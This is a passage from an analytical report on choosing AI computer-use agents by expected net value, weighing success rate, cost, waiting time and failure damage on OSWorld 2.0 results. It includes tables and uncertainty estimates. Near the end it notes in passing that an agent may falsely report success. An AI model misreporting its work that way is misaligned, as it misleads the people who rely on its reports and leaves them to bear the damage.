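Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models in dollars. They put a price on each error, each second of delay and each question a model declines to answer, add these to the cost of running the model, and choose the model with the lowest total. This method can pick between a cheap, unreliable model and an expensive, accurate one, which a Pareto frontier can't do.

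The user still has to set the dollar prices of mistakes and delays, because these differ between organizations. In the paper's examples, a mistake in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, while a minute's delay might cost $1. A mistake by an online shop's search engine might cost only $1, but even a tenth of a second of delay drives customers away.

Zellinger and Thomson also make the best case for a single ranking. They tested six models on difficult mathematics questions and found that, if delay doesn't matter, reasoning models are the better value once a mistake costs more than one cent. They conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because its mistakes are likely to cost far more than its use. That is hard to dispute when an answer costs a few cents, but if a failed attempt can cost $72, people need to calculate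 whether mistakes would still cost more than using the model.

### A rule for choosing an agent

The section on combined scores valued an attempt at $pV - c$, where $V$ is the value of a completed task, $p$ the success rate and $c$ the cost. That leaves out time and damage. If an attempt takes $T$ hours, each hour of waiting costs the user $w$ dollars, and a failed attempt does $H$ dollars of damage on average, the expected net value becomes

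$$U = pV - c - wT - (1-p)H$$

The user should choose the agent with the highest $U$, or none if every agent's $U$ is negative.

On short tasks, this rule often gives the same answer as a success ranking. In the OSWorld results from Aggarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort was one of the joint leaders. It scored 10 points higher than the best cheaper option, GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, and cost 7.9 cents more per task. If we treat the scores as success rates and ignore time and damage, Gemini is the better choice for any task worth more than 79 cents.

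A buyer with such tasks can rank agents by success and use cost to break ties. Time would change the choice only if waiting costs the buyer more than $40 an hour, because GPT-6 Astra at low effort saves about 38 seconds per task but costs 42 cents more.

One ranking is also enough when one agent is at least as good as the others on everything the user cares about, or when a researcher only wants to know what models can do.

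### Working the rule on OSWorld 2.0

The long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* give a less simple answer. The June 2026 results don't include task times or the cost of failures, so this calculation sets $w$ and $H$ to zero. Agent B then becomes a better choice than a cheaper, less successful agent A when

$$V > \frac{c_B - c_A}{p_B - p_A}$$

which is the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. This is where the thresholds in the section on combined scores come from. MiniMax M3 breaks even at 2.40/0.046, or about $52. Opus 4.7 with batching overtakes it at 31.20/0.136, or about $229, and Opus 4.8 with batching overtakes Opus 4.7 at 38.80/0.024, or about $1,617.

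The table shows the expected net value of one attempt for different values of a completed task.

| Value of a completed task | MiniMax M3 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −$0.56 | −$20.30 | −$26.32 | −$64.16 | None |
| $100 | $2.20 | −$12.50 | −$15.40 | −$51.80 | MiniMax M3 |
| $250 | $9.10 | $7.00 | $11.90 | −$20.90 | Opus 4.7 |
| $1,000 | $43.60 | $104.50 | $148.40 | $133.60 | Opus 4.7 |
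| $2,000 | $89.60 | $234.50 | $330.40 | $339.60 | Opus 4.8 |

GPT-5.5 is on the frontier of success and cost, but it is never the best choice because it lies below the convex hull described in the previous section. It is a better choice than MiniMax only when a completed task is worth more than $275, and than Opus 4.7 only when the task is worth less than $156. A 20% price cut would make GPT-5.5 the best choice for tasks worth between about $214 and $254.

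The value of a completed task usually depends on what the alternative would cost. A skilled person paid $40 an hour would cost $64 for a task of median length, 1.6 hours. If a completed task is worth $64, only MiniMax has a positive net value, at 54 cents per attempt before the cost of checking the work. Opus 4.7 is the best choice only if the person's time costs more than about $143 an hour.

The September results are much more favorable to the strongest agents. If partial credit is worth a proportional share of a task's full value, then for any task worth more than about $41, Astra at xhigh effort is the best of the configurations Aggarwal and colleagues priced. At $64 a task, it is now reasonable to choose the most capable configuration, provided that partly finished work is useful and takes little effort to check.

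### How far to trust the thresholds

The $1,617 threshold is very uncertain because calculating it means dividing by a difference of only 2.4 percentage points, or between two and three tasks out of 108. *OSWorld 2.0* gives Opus 4.8's completion rate as 20.6% in some places and 20.5% in others, and switching from one figure to the other raises the threshold to $1,687.

Sampling error matters far more. If the two success rates came from independent samples, the 95% interval for their difference would run from about −8 to +13 points. Opus 4.8 would become worthwhile at about $300 if the true difference were +13 points, but would never be worth its extra cost if the difference were zero or negative. A paired comparison could narrow the interval, but it couldn't show that a lead this small is significant. Even if Opus 4.8 had solved every task that Opus 4.7 solved and three more, McNemar's statistic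 would be 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance.

The threshold between MiniMax and Opus 4.7 is steadier. The same rough method gives a range from about $143 to $587.

A buyer doesn't need to know the exact value of a task to use these results. Zellinger and Thomson suggest calculating the best choice at several prices, and find that it is often the same over a wide range. Here, Opus 4.7 is the best choice for tasks worth from a few hundred dollars to well over a thousand. Even for a task worth $2,000, choosing it over Opus 4.8 loses only about $9 per attempt. If the two are really equally successful, choosing Opus 4.8 wastes about $39 per attempt, so Opus 4.7 is the safer choice.

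### Deadlines and the price of waiting

With a deadline, $p$ becomes the probability of finishing in time. The June results don't include times, but a stricter limit on turns has a similar effect. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists results that match the ones Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) attributes to a 150-step budget. The task counts below come from the published percentages.

| Configuration | Tasks completed out of 108 | Cost of the whole run |
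|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh, batched | 14 | $1,880 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max, one action per turn | 5 | $1,030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium, one action per turn | 5 | $410 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | 2 | $87 |

GPT-5.5 completed nine more tasks than Sonnet at medium effort for an extra $1,470, or about $163 each. So it is the best choice under this limit for any task worth more than $163, although it was never the best with 500 steps. The lower limit barely affects GPT-5.5 because it averages 95 turns when it can take 500. The list doesn't include Opus with batching, which would probably have done better under a limit on turns.

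When there is no fixed deadline, the choice can depend on how much waiting costs. On the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues ran, Astra at high effort cost $4.48 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort, but it finished about 19 minutes sooner and scored 15 points higher. If waiting costs more than about $14 an hour, the time saved is worth more than the extra $4.48, so Astra is the better choice whatever the task is worth. If the user can do other work in the meantime, waiting may cost almost nothing, and Gemini is better for tasks worth less than about $30.

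Someone short of time can also pay for parallel attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* gives the example of majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This multiplies the cost but takes little longer than one attempt if all of them run at once. For a GUI agent, each attempt needs its own copy of the computer, and the user needs a reliable way to choose the best result.

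### When failures do harm

With waiting left out, the rule rearranges to

$$U = p(V+H) - (c+H)$$

When two agents do the same average damage per failure, $c+H$ differs between them only by their cost, so the choice between them depends on $V+H$, which corresponds to what Zellinger and Thomson call the price of error. Raising $H$ favors the more reliable agent, as raising $V$ does. But it also makes every agent less worth using, because even the best one in the June results failed about 80% of the time.

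If each failure does $50 of damage, none of these agents is worth running until a task is worth about $409, when Opus 4.7 becomes worthwhile. At $200 of damage per failure, the minimum task value rises to about $1,084. Once a failure costs more than about $8, MiniMax is no longer the best choice for a task of any value, and a few minutes of cleanup could easily cost more than that.

The cost of a failure is hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333. Elsewhere in the same example, they put the cost at about $1,000. Both estimates leave out harm to patients who never sue, so they are better suited to a hospital's budget than to deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

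A false report of success can do more damage than an admitted failure, so a buyer should use a separate $H$ for each agent if the benchmark includes data on false reports. Harm during successful attempts, such as exposing a secret key, needs its own term because $(1-p)H$ counts only failures.

### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark can't know each user's values for $V$, $w$ and $H$, but it can publish what users need to apply their own. The minimum is:

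- The configuration, including the model version, harness, reasoning effort, limits and any built-in pauses.
- The definition of a step, with separate counts of actions and turns.
- The success rate with an interval, and the result of every attempt at every task so that readers can make paired comparisons.
- The median task time and a slower figure, such as the 90th percentile, with the test date and hardware.
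- Fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output tokens, with hidden reasoning included in the output.
- The prices used to calculate costs, and their date.
- The actions the agent was free to use, and how often it used each kind.

*OSWorld 2.0* publishes much of the configuration, including its three-second pause after each action and the type of virtual machine. But its main results leave out input tokens and task time, so readers can't recalculate costs at new prices or apply a deadline in minutes.

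A leaderboard can include several measures and still have a simple default order. Epoch AI charts only the completion rate for *OSWorld 2.0*, but its downloadable data include the partial score, reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget and estimated cost. Kapoor and colleagues built a prototype web page that recalculates the trade-off between accuracy and cost when readers enter current token prices. A GUI leaderboard could also let users enter what a completed task, an hour's wait and a failure are worth to them, then rank the agents accordingly.
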